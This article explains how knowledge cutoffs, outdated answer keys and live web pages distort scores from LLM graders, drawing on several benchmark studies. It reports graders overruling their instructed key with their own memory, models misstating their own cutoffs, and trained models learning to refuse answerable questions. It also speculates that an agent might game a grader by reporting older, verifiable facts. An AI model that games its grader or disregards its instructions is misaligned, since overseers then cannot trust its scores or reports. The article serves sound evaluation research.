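# Time in automated grading: knowledge cutoffs, changing facts and repeatable scores

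## The dates that determine a grade

An automated grader is a program that scores work done by another program or by a person. The work, called the submission, may be a one-line answer, a long report or the record of what an AI agent (a system that carries out a task with software tools) did. Most graders today are large language models, systems that learn from huge collections of text to produce text. Such a grader returns a score, a preference between two submissions or a written critique. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers use the results to compare models, reward models during training and filter training data. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic methods, such as checking for an exact match with a stored answer, are cheap but handle open-ended work badly.

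Many submissions contain claims about facts that can change. To check such a claim, a grader needs a source of facts, and every source has a date. If the fact changed between that date and the day of the claim, the grader can fail a correct claim or pass an incorrect one.

### Where a grader gets its facts

The simplest grader works from its own knowledge. You et al. write the verdict of a grader without tools as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the model, x is the submission and C is whatever the developer supplies with it, such as a scoring guide or worked examples. The model gets no other evidence, so if C contains no facts about the subject, it can only compare the claims with what it learned in training. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that a model may have learned nothing about a recent event or an obscure subject, and that its verdict does not reveal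 this.

A developer can fill that gap by adding an answer key, a stored correct answer, to C. (Many papers call it a reference or gold answer.) The model then only has to decide whether the submission means the same as the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) states that in this form of grading, the grader should assess the answer against the key even when the key contradicts what the model learned in training. The next section covers whether models follow this rule. Even if a model follows it perfectly, its grades will be out of date if the key is.

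The third common form of grader has a search tool and gathers evidence before it decides. You et al. describe the process as a loop. At each step the grader chooses an action, such as opening a page, querying a database or running code, and adds the result to its notes. When it stops, it derives the verdict from those notes. They argue that the extra work is justified because some decisive facts appear neither in the submission nor in the supplied materials, such as whether a recommended drug dose matches the current prescribing information.

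Developers differ in how freely they let graders consult the web. The grader in *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), built for web-research tasks, has no answer key and runs no searches. It opens only the pages that the agent cited, and if all of them fail to load because of a timeout or a similar access problem, it records the answer as unverifiable instead of wrong. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test set for graders, contains a looser instruction to open the pages that the submission refers to and, if it refers to none, to search for authoritative sources. Live grading means checking a submission against web pages as they stand at the time of grading.

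A single grader can also combine these forms. Badshah and colleagues have their grader answer from its own knowledge first and measure how uncertain it is. The grader searches the web only when it is uncertain, and it abstains if the search does not settle the matter. This saves money, but it means that one verdict in a batch may rest on facts from the end of the model's training and the next on a page that changed this morning.

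### Five dates

Two of the dates that determine a grade are task time and grading time. Task time is the date and hour when the graded system made its claim or took its action. Grading time is the date and hour when the grader scores the submission. The two may be minutes or years apart, and regrading a submission changes only its grading time.

The grader's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Such a date exists because developers train most language models on data collected at a specific moment, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) explain in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. The cutoff stays the same no matter when someone runs the model. Researchers usually take the date from the model's developer, as Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) do in *BlindToChange* when they select recent events for testing search agents.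 The graded system has a training cutoff too, but if it can search the web, it may report facts much newer than its own cutoff, and newer than the grader's.

An answer key has its own date, the day someone last confirmed the answer. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle changing facts, gives this date as 31 December 2024 and keeps it separate from the cutoffs of the models tested. Often nobody states the key's date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, whose key names China as the most populous country. In 2025 the answer was India. SelfAware's release date is a poor substitute for the date of its key, because the set drew on older question sets and an answer may already have been years old at release.

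The date of the evidence is the hardest to establish, since a single web page can have a publication date, a last-edit date and the date on which an archive copied it. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, separate publication from archiving. An archive copy made before a claim proves that the page existed when the claim appeared, but a later copy doesn't show whether it did, because the page may have been online for years before it was archived. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses the earliest day on which the public could have verified the claim, which for a court ruling is the day of its public release. Its instructions to the checking model separate that date from whether the claim is true. In live grading, the publication date matters less than it seems to, because the grader reads whatever the page contains at grading time, including yesterday's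 edits to an old article.

### How long a fact holds

These dates matter because most facts of practical interest hold only for an interval. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) represents such a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with a start and an end. For example, Barack Obama's presidency of the United States runs from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017. Zhu and colleagues store a list of successive values for each property, such as the holders of an office or the teams in an athlete's career.

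The intervals are not always as simple as this notation suggests. The same value can hold in separate periods, as with "when Donald Trump was the president", and Zhu and colleagues leave such phrases out of their questions for that reason. An old source can therefore be right by accident. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* was the most recent winner when the paper was written and had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 might have given the correct answer without knowing of the later award. A newer document also doesn't always end the interval of an older one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses the technical standards of the internet, where some new documents replace an old one and others only amend it. An amended document is still in force, so an answer that cites it is still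 correct.

Many requests have more than one good answer, and an event can change which answers are good. Phukan and colleagues call a request sensitive to an event if the set of valid answers differs before and after it. Their example is a request for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The Bayeux Tapestry Museum is normally an obvious stop, but it is closed until October 2027, so an itinerary that includes it is no longer valid. The request doesn't mention the museum or include a word such as "latest" or "current", so these words are an unreliable guide to which submissions depend on a date. A grader that has no search tool and whose training ended before the closure would have no reason to object to the itinerary.

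How fast facts change decides how much a wrong date costs. Vu and colleagues sort the questions in FreshQA, their collection of 600, partly by this measure:

- *Never-changing* answers almost never change. The breed of dog for which Queen Elizabeth II was famous is one.
- *Slow-changing* answers typically change over several years, like the number of models that Tesla sells. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) reuses the class and puts its upper limit at ten years.
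- *Fast-changing* answers typically change within a year or less, like the most recent winner of an annual prize.

A fact classed as never-changing may still have become true on a particular date. Vu and colleagues use that class for the question of whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. The novel entered it in 2023 and will presumably stay there, but the correct entry in a 2022 answer key would have been "no".

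Adding a date can also turn a fast-changing claim into a never-changing one. "The latest version is 4.2" may soon be false, but later releases can't make "On 3 March the latest version was 4.2" false. Much of the trouble with dates in grading comes from treating an undated claim as if its date were obvious.

### One correct claim, three failing grades

In an invented example, an agent reports on 3 March that the latest version of a software library is 4.2. That is true from 20 February, when the library's maintainers release 4.2, until 28 March, when they release 4.3. The grader's training ended the previous autumn, when the latest version was 3.9. The answer key's writer entered 4.1 on 15 January and has not checked it since. Grading takes place on 10 April, when the project page shows 4.3.

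| Source of facts | Date of the source | Latest version in the source | Verdict on "4.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own knowledge | Training cutoff, previous autumn | 3.9 | Wrong |
| Answer key | 15 January | 4.1 | Wrong |
| Live project page | Grading time, 10 April | 4.3 | Wrong |
| Saved copy of the project page | Task time, 3 March | 4.2 | Right |

All three common forms of grader mark a correct claim wrong, so a majority vote among them would not help. Their written explanations would probably differ, though. A grader working from its own knowledge might write that version 4.2 does not exist, while a grader with the live page open might write that 4.2 is out of date.

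A grader using the same sources can also accept a false claim. If the agent had copied 4.1 from an old tutorial, its answer would have been wrong on 3 March but would have matched the answer key. If it had named 4.3, which was not yet released, its answer would have matched the live page on 10 April.

Each grader in effect tests whether the claim was true on the date of the grader's source. The verdict is sound if the fact did not change between that date and the date that should govern the grade. For the Queen's dogs, any of the sources would work. For a library with a release every month or two, a source that is ten weeks off will often be wrong. The next three sections cover how often this happens with real graders, keys and pages. A live page can still support a correct grade, because many projects list their past releases with dates. A grader that has the task time and reads the list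 can work out that 4.2 was current on 3 March. The mistake is comparing the claim with the newest entry instead of the one that was current at the task time.

### Three standards for the same claim

The example assumed that 3 March is the date that should determine the grade. This is one of three standards that people who build graders have adopted. Suppose a claim is true from *a* until *b*, task time is *t* and grading time is *g*.

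A claim is true at task time if it was true when the system made it, that is, if *a* ≤ *t* < *b*. Shah and colleagues build this standard into their questions, which all have the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?" They then pair two identical answers that cite the same old document. The answer is wrong in the first case, where D falls after the document was replaced, and right in the second, where D falls before. A grader that objects to every old citation grades only the first case correctly.

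A claim has support at task time if the evidence available at *t* justified it. Lu and Setiawan argue for this standard in fact-checking, and they keep a piece of evidence only if it is dated on or before the date of the claim. One method in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (2020) had already applied the same restriction, on the grounds that fact-checkers can use only the information they have at the time.

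A claim is valid at grading time if it is still true when the grader scores it, that is, if *a* ≤ *g* < *b*. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose this standard for *EverydayBench*, a set of everyday tasks such as shopping and trip planning, because a result that rests on outdated pages is less useful to the person who acts on it. Their grader opens the agent's cited pages at grading time. If an agent recommends a backpack under $75 and the price then rises, the recommendation can lose its support although the agent did nothing wrong.

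The agent's report of version 4.2 passes on truth at task time. It also passes on support, because the project page showed 4.2 on 3 March. It fails on validity at grading time, because 4.3 was out by 10 April. The live page's grade of "wrong" in the table is therefore an error under the first two standards and correct under the third. The answer key's "wrong" is harder to defend, because it is based on the facts on 15 January, a date not used in any of the standards.

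Whether a claim is true is also a separate question from whether the available evidence supports it. Suppose that on 3 March a mistake on the project's website had left 4.1 in every public listing. An agent that reported 4.1 would have made a false claim with good support, while one that guessed 4.2 would have made a true claim that no available evidence justified.

Real cases of this kind are harder, because the truth may stay unsettled for years. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook treated it as false and removed posts that repeated it. On 27 May 2021 the company allowed the posts back, as the hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. The claim concerns a past event, so its truth did not change between those dates, but the information available to a fact-checker did. Grading by truth at task time requires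 knowing how the virus arose, while grading by support at task time requires knowing what a careful reader could have found in April 2020. The section on judging a claim by what could be known at the time covers which standard suits which purpose.

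## Graders whose training data ends before the submission

All three standards require facts at least as recent as the claim. A language model that grades from its own knowledge lacks those facts whenever the claim is about something that happened after its training cutoff.

### How a newer fact becomes a mistake

A submission may state a fact that is newer than the grader's training data, such as the release of version 4.2 of the software library. The grader compares the claim with what it learned in training, finds either an older value, 3.9, or nothing at all, and treats the mismatch as an error in the submission. It will tend to call the claim wrong if it recalls an older value, and may call it invented if it recalls nothing. A model has no memory of either a product released last month or one that never existed, so it can't tell them apart from memory alone.

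The same gap can make a grader too lenient, as with the closed museum in the Normandy itinerary. In a similar example from Phukan and colleagues, a user asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book. Tony Hoare was an obvious suggestion until he died on 5 March 2026.

Out-of-date models may give answers without warning that they could be outdated. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was asked indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. Its answer relied on older and less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, or that the model's information might be old. As a grader, the model would probably have marked down a report that cited the new limit.

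### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

A developer might try to avoid the problem by trusting the grader only on information from before its training cutoff. This works only if the cutoff is a sharp and reliable date, which Pęzik and colleagues set out to check.

They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then picked by hand 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. That is about seven questions per week. The tested models answered every question without search and were told to write "I don't know" instead of guessing. Another model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, compared each answer with the key and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points.

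If the scores are ordered by the dates of the events, they should fall sharply where the training data ends. Pęzik and colleagues located the falls with an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into segments with different average scores. PELT penalizes each extra division, so it adds one only when the change in the average is large enough to outweigh the penalty. It does not require the number of falls to be set in advance.

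The table compares the results for six models with the cutoff that the developer states and the one that the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured falls in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
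| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

For GPT-4o, the stated cutoff, the measured cutoff and the date the model gives when asked all agree. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the stated cutoff is ten months later than the measured one, and the date the model gives is two years too early. Asking a grader for its cutoff is therefore an unreliable way to find it.

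Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. It declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period, although all of those events came before its stated cutoff. A grader like this would lack knowledge of much of 2024 even though, according to its documentation, its training data covers that year.

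In twelve of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, from nine developers, the first fall comes in February 2023. They suggest that a double fall reflects separate stages of training. That may be right, but a common cause, such as shared web data or a change in the questions around that month, would explain the shared date more easily than nine training schedules that happened to coincide. The later falls may not mark the end of the training data either, because a model may have learned about recent events and still decline to discuss them. The benchmark therefore estimates the earliest date at which the training data is likely to have ended. A small test of this kind on the subject to be graded would be more informative for choosing a grader than any published date.

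### When the answer key contradicts the grader's memory

An answer key should make the grader's knowledge cutoff irrelevant. *Judging Against the Reference* tests whether graders follow the key when it contradicts what they learned in training.

The experiment uses 1,000 questions from each of three general collections, NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from the August 2025 version of FreshQA, the set that includes changing facts. For each question, the researchers replaced the correct key with a false one. In the main version of the test, the false key is of the same type as the correct one, such as another person or another number. GPT-4o then wrote two full-sentence answers, one that agrees with the correct key and one that agrees with the false key. Matching each answer with each key gives four pairings, shown here for the question of how many campuses the University of California has.

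| Key given to the grader | Submitted answer | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | Incorrect |

None of the four is difficult for a grader that follows its instructions. With N questions, each key condition produces 2N verdicts, and accuracy is the share of them that match the required verdict:

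ACC(key) = (number of required verdicts given under that key) / 2N

Gap = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

A gap near zero means the grader follows the key whether or not the key matches its own answer. A grader that rejected everything would score 50% in both conditions, so accuracy close to 50% under the swapped key is very poor.

The researchers tested thirteen graders: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. These are some of their accuracies on FreshQA with same-type swaps.

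| Grader | Original key | Swapped key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 93.9% |

GPT-4o's average combines two very different rates. Under the swapped key, it correctly rejected the original answer 94.0% of the time but accepted the answer that matched the key only 34.6% of the time. GPT-5 accepted 98.5% of the matching answers. Most of its errors came from passing answers that were true but contradicted the key, which it did 8.2% of the time. If the swapped key stood for a new fact and the original for an old one, GPT-4o would often fail up-to-date answers and GPT-5 would occasionally pass outdated ones.

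Swapping in a reference answer of a different type, such as a place for a question about a person, reduced accuracy more. GPT-4o's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, and GPT-5's from 87.0% to 80.6%. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones from the same family.

Two further versions of the test suggest that memory causes the gap. In one, the researchers replaced the original key with a grader's own answer on questions where the two differed. The gap almost vanished, so the graders could follow a replaced key when it matched their own answer. In the other, the swapped key was either a famous person or an obscure one. The gap was larger with famous people, about whom a model has learned more.

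The researchers also tried to reduce the gap by changing GPT-4o's instructions. Telling it to rely only on the key reduced the gap for same-type swaps on FreshQA from 32.8 points to 21.5. Asking it to reason step by step before the verdict raised the gap to 35.0, and taking a majority vote over five such attempts raised it to 39.6. Across the four question sets and both types of swap, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers read 100 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all of them, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. In one case, about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, both the key and the submission named Bing Russell. GPT-4o failed the submission on the grounds that the key was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan.

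Reasoning can also help. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, trained to think before it answers, did far better than the ordinary version. The smaller Qwen 3 4B gained less, and its reasoning version was no better with type-changing swaps. Current graders may behave more like GPT-5 than GPT-4o, since the newest model in the test dates from August 2025.

A more serious limit on what this result shows about cutoffs is that the swapped answers are false, whereas real updates are true and usually plausible. Version 4.2 could easily follow 3.9, but no recent event could have given the University of California another 116 campuses. A grader that rejects the answer 126 is disobeying its instructions, but the answer is in fact wrong. The gap was also smallest for FreshQA's fast-changing questions, probably because models learn such facts less firmly. Those facts are the most likely to have changed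 since training, so GPT-4o would probably lose fewer points on ordinary updates than the 32.8 it lost here. The exceptions would be facts that seem permanent but can change, such as whether a person is alive or a famous museum is open.

A direct test would give graders true claims about events after their cutoffs and count how many they reject. Neither *Judging Against the Reference* nor *LLMLagBench* reports such a count, though *LLMLagBench* comes close without being designed for it. Its grader, DeepSeek-V3-0324, has a measured cutoff of July 2024 but graded answers about events up to autumn 2025, with an answer key. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Pęzik and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the later events. They also warn that the grader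 could accept "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025", even though the key gives the date of his death, because the claim is plausible given its older training data. The example is hypothetical, but they do find occasional full marks for answers about events after a model's cutoff.

### When the verdicts become training rewards

A wrong grade on a test affects one score, but in reinforcement learning, where a developer rewards a model for answers that a grader accepts, it can change how the model behaves later. Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a model learns from its grader this way in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*.

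In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only when the model was right more than half the time. Several graders were language models that had no answer key and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one of these graders, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold, and at the strictest setting the grader accepted only 35% of answers.

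The strict grader rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama gave to training questions about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama was tested on questions that had not appeared in training. It said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals that it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire, but it continued to name the capitals of present-day countries. It could still name most of the former capitals too. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

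To confirm the cause, they copied a grader's verdicts and changed by hand only those on the twelve training answers. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of unseen questions about the capitals of former states when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A majority vote of five graders did not prevent this, because all five were uncertain about the same answers. The loss of the category did not show in overall accuracy or in the overall rate of "I don't know".

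This blind spot came from slightly low probabilities on one kind of question combined with a very strict threshold, not from a training cutoff. The grader gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, a fact that long predates any cutoff, but rejected the answer because the threshold was above 0.98. In a separate check on general trivia, the same grader could answer 67–81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer.

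A cutoff could still produce a similar result by another route. In these experiments, the model applied a learned pattern to new questions when it could recognise the pattern from the question, and a recent year or the word "latest" is easy to recognise. A grader that keeps rejecting correct answers about recent events might teach a model to avoid the subject. One result supports this indirectly, by showing that false rejections did harm even when they came from plain text matching and not from a grader's uncertainty. On NQ-Open, the ordinary answer key was too narrow and rejected 37–39% of the correct answers, and the models trained with it learned to refuse questions of all kinds.

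Yue and Vance's results don't support a numerical estimate of this risk, though. Their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and no access to search, and could hardly have learned to give answers that weren't already in their knowledge. An agent that finds new facts on the web might react to false rejections differently, for instance by reporting older facts that the grader can verify from its training data. Yue and Vance recommend counting a grader's rejections by kind of question before training starts. For a grader with a cutoff, it makes sense to count them by the date of the fact as well.

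### Telling the grader the date

The easiest remedy is to state today's date and the training cutoff in the grader's instructions. The developer has to supply both because some models badly misstate their own cutoffs. With these dates, a grader can infer that it may have missed, say, eight months of events, but it still has to identify which claims those events might affect.

Phukan and colleagues provide the best evidence on that point, but they tested agents that answer requests, so any conclusion about graders is an inference. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the cutoffs of the eight models they tested. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as whether Tony Hoare is alive, and indirect requests that never mention the person, like the one for a foreword. They kept an indirect request only if the model suggested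 the person in all three attempts with search off. If the model stopped suggesting the person once search was on, it had presumably found the news.

In one of the two arrangements, every model had the same search tool and the same instructions, which gave the date and the model's cutoff and told it to search before answering anything that might depend on recent events. With little reasoning effort, the median model was still 42.5 percentage points less accurate on indirect requests about deaths than on the direct questions. With high effort, the gap was 21.8 points. For departures from office, the gap was 13.0 points with little effort and 8.2 points with high effort.

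So the two dates, even with an instruction to search, did not reliably make the models check. How much they helped is unclear, because the other arrangement used each provider's own search tool and default instructions, so several things differed. The dates are easy to add, and may make a grader less likely to call an unfamiliar product fictional.

A grader has one advantage over these agents, because it can see the claims in the submission. Reading "the latest version is 4.2" is close to being asked directly what the latest version is. But "Tony Hoare could write the foreword" assumes that he is alive without mentioning it. If graders behave like the agents, they should do reasonably well with stated claims and worse with unstated assumptions.

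### A verdict of "unable to verify"

A grader that can only mark answers right or wrong has to guess about events after its cutoff. A third verdict, "unable to verify", lets it report that it has no basis to decide. Liu and colleagues' web-research grader already has such a verdict for pages that fail to load, and Badshah and colleagues let their grader abstain when a search is inconclusive.

The verdict is useful only if the grader uses it in the right cases, and models differ widely in this. *LLMLagBench* gives indirect evidence, from models that were answering questions instead of grading. On events after the last fall in their scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%, although all three had the same option to say "I don't know". Models may abstain less often when a known fact has changed. Most of the questions concern new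 events, for which a model has no older answer, but for a changed fact it does have one and may give that answer instead of abstaining.

Asking a grader to be careful may have little effect. Yue and Vance told their Qwen grader to accept an answer only if it was certain the answer was fully correct. Its acceptance rate fell from 70% to 68% for one model's answers and from 80% to 76% for the other's. The probability behind the verdict gave them much finer control. A developer could treat a high probability as "correct", a low one as "wrong" and the range between as "unable to verify". The 0.96 for Rome would then have counted as slightly uncertain instead of wrong. This would not help if the grader were confident in outdated information.

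Counting the claims that the grader sets aside as failures repeats the original error, and counting them as passes rewards invention. Leaving them out can inflate the score. Suppose a report makes 70 claims about events before the grader's cutoff, of which 63 are correct, and 30 about later events, of which 15 are correct. Its true accuracy is 78%. If the grader judges the older claims perfectly and omits the newer ones, the report scores 63 out of 70, or 90%. The omitted claims are the recent ones, which may be why the report was commissioned. A score that leaves out claims needs the share of unverified claims next to it, and a person or a grader with better evidence needs to check those claims.

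### Supplying dated evidence

Giving the grader evidence from outside the model deals with the cause of the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a grader depends on such evidence when it can't answer a question itself. Human annotators labelled 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Five language models then graded the responses with no answer key, with a key they had written themselves or with a key written by a person.

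On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement with the annotators was 0.21 without an answer key, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement rose only to 0.24 with a key GPT-4o wrote itself, but to 0.67 with a human-written key. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 0.21, 0.34 and 0.72. These questions don't concern recent events, but the result probably applies to those too. A grader that doesn't know about version 4.2 won't learn about it by writing its own answer first, so it has to be given the new fact.

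This worked well in a simple case, when Phukan and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as their grader. For the direct questions, the scoring rule included the new fact: a response was correct only if it said that the person had died or had left office. The grader's scores matched a human's on 198 of 200 responses about deaths and on all 200 about offices. The model came out in July 2026 and the events date from February to June, so many of them probably happened after its training data ended.

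That is much better than GPT-4o's performance with swapped keys. The graders and tasks differ, but one likely reason is that the new facts were true and easy to believe. A developer can make an update more believable by including its source and date. "The project page on 3 March listed 4.2, released on 20 February" explains why the grader remembers 3.9, whereas a bare "4.2" leaves the conflict unexplained. Neither *Judging Against the Reference* nor Krumdick and colleagues compare a bare key with a dated source, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence must also be correct for the date that governs the grade.

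### Giving the grader search

Somebody has to find and date the evidence for each submission, which is a lot of work if the submissions are long and varied. A search tool lets the grader do this instead. Tests by Phukan and colleagues suggest that getting agents to search is usually harder than getting them to find the fact once they do. With high effort, the agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly every arrangement. On indirect requests about deaths, the agent had run no relevant search in at least 75% of failures for 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort.

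Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. With the shared search tool and low effort, it ran no search on 68% of the indirect requests about deaths, and its accuracy was 26.5%. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time, about as often as the other models. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% at low effort to 94.5% at high effort. On average, the gain in accuracy from higher effort almost exactly matched the drop in failures where the model hadn't run a relevant search.

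This suggests that developers shouldn't leave the decision to search entirely to the grader. They can require at least one search for every factual claim and log the queries, so that a verdict reached without a search is easy to spot. Claims that a submission takes for granted are harder to cover. Phukan and colleagues point out that an agent would have to list everything its answer assumes and check each assumption for every person it might recommend, so the number of checks grows quickly. They suggest prioritizing assumptions that are likely to have changed and those the answer depends on heavily. The second criterion matters because a person's death is unlikely but would invalidate any recommendation of them.

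Search also doesn't guarantee the grader will use what it finds. In some of the failures, the agent recommended the person even though the news was already in its search results. GPT-4o similarly overruled its key, and a grader could make the same mistake even with the page open.

A grader that searches diligently and believes what it reads has current knowledge, but its verdict then depends on what the web contains on the day it looks. In the software example, search replaces the outdated 3.9 with the 4.3 that the project page shows on 10 April.

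## Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key protects grades from later edits to web pages because the grader checks against a stored answer. But if the fact itself changes, a grader that follows the key will fail submissions that give the new, correct answer.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instructs its grader to assume that the key is always correct. A grader that follows this instruction, as GPT-4o often didn't in the previous section, scores answers against the key even when the key is out of date.

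### Why a newer model can score lower

SelfAware's key still names China as the most populous country. A model whose training data ends in 2021 would probably answer "China" and earn the point, while a model trained in 2025 may answer "India" and lose it. The older model would do better on this question because its knowledge comes from the same period as the key, not because it is more accurate.

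On questions whose answers have changed since the key was written, a model with newer knowledge scores lower than one with older knowledge, because it gives the current answer more often and the key still lists the old one. An old model with a search tool loses points in the same way.

### Checking five question sets against the web

Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of outdated answers in five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with answer keys) that researchers still use widely. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain general factual questions, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and SelfAware tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer.

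They first used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a verifiable answer that can change. The model classified each question three times, and they kept the majority label. On 150 questions that three people had also labelled, it found every time-sensitive question, and it was right 90% of the time overall. Its errors were all stable questions that it labelled time-sensitive.

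On 18 and 19 July 2025, the researchers looked up current answers to the selected questions. Their program tried Wikipedia first, but found answers there for only 22.3% of the questions. For the rest, it split each question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping when Qwen2.5-14B judged the evidence sufficient. Eight models then answered the same questions, and a language model decided which answers stated the same fact. People who checked a sample of those decisions agreed with 97% of them.

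This gives three answers to each time-sensitive question *i*: the key *yᵢ*, the current answer from the web *yᵢ\** and the model's answer *ŷᵢ*. With *N* such questions, Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions with *yᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ\**) / *N*

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number with *ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ\** and *ŷᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*) / *N*

Temporal Alignment Gap = (number with *ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ\** − number with *ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*) / *N*

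The drift score depends only on the benchmark and is the share of its keys that don't match the web. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a particular model's answer matches the web but is marked wrong. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy measured against the web minus its accuracy measured against the key, so a positive gap means that the key understates the model's accuracy.

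GPT-4o-mini's results on the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions show how the measures fit together. These shares follow from the published rates:

| | Agrees with the web | Disagrees with the web |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the key | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Disagrees with the key | 24.1% | 52.0% |

The model is right on 37.0% of the questions according to the web and on 23.9% according to the key, an alignment gap of about 13 points. The misleading rate, the share of questions where the model's answer is right according to the web but wrong according to the key, is 24.1%. It doesn't count the 11.0% of questions where an outdated answer earned a point.

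### How many keys were outdated

These are the results for all five benchmarks. The last column gives the lowest and highest misleading rates among the eight models.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 9.16–19.92% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 7.56–17.11% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 9.52–24.06% |
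| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 8.13–23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 10.51–22.46% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that between 24.19% and 63.78% of the time-sensitive answer keys were outdated by 19 July 2025. Both figures are probably mistakes, because they also appear in another of the paper's tables as the shares of Natural Questions and BoolQ questions on which Qwen2.5-14B agreed with the web.

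They also conflict with the other results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the web on 77.78% of the BoolQ questions, including 17.11% where it disagreed with the key. On the remaining 60.67% it agreed with both, so the key and the web must have agreed with each other. At most 39.33% of the keys can therefore be outdated, not 63.78%. The key and the web must also differ wherever the model agrees with only one of them, which gives a minimum of about 30% for BoolQ and 35% for Natural Questions, well above the published 24.19%. These limits assume that the model comparing the answers was consistent, which it mostly seems to have been. The other three drift scores fit the rest of the data to within about a point. Roughly a third of the time-sensitive keys probably disagreed with the web, and possibly more in Natural Questions.

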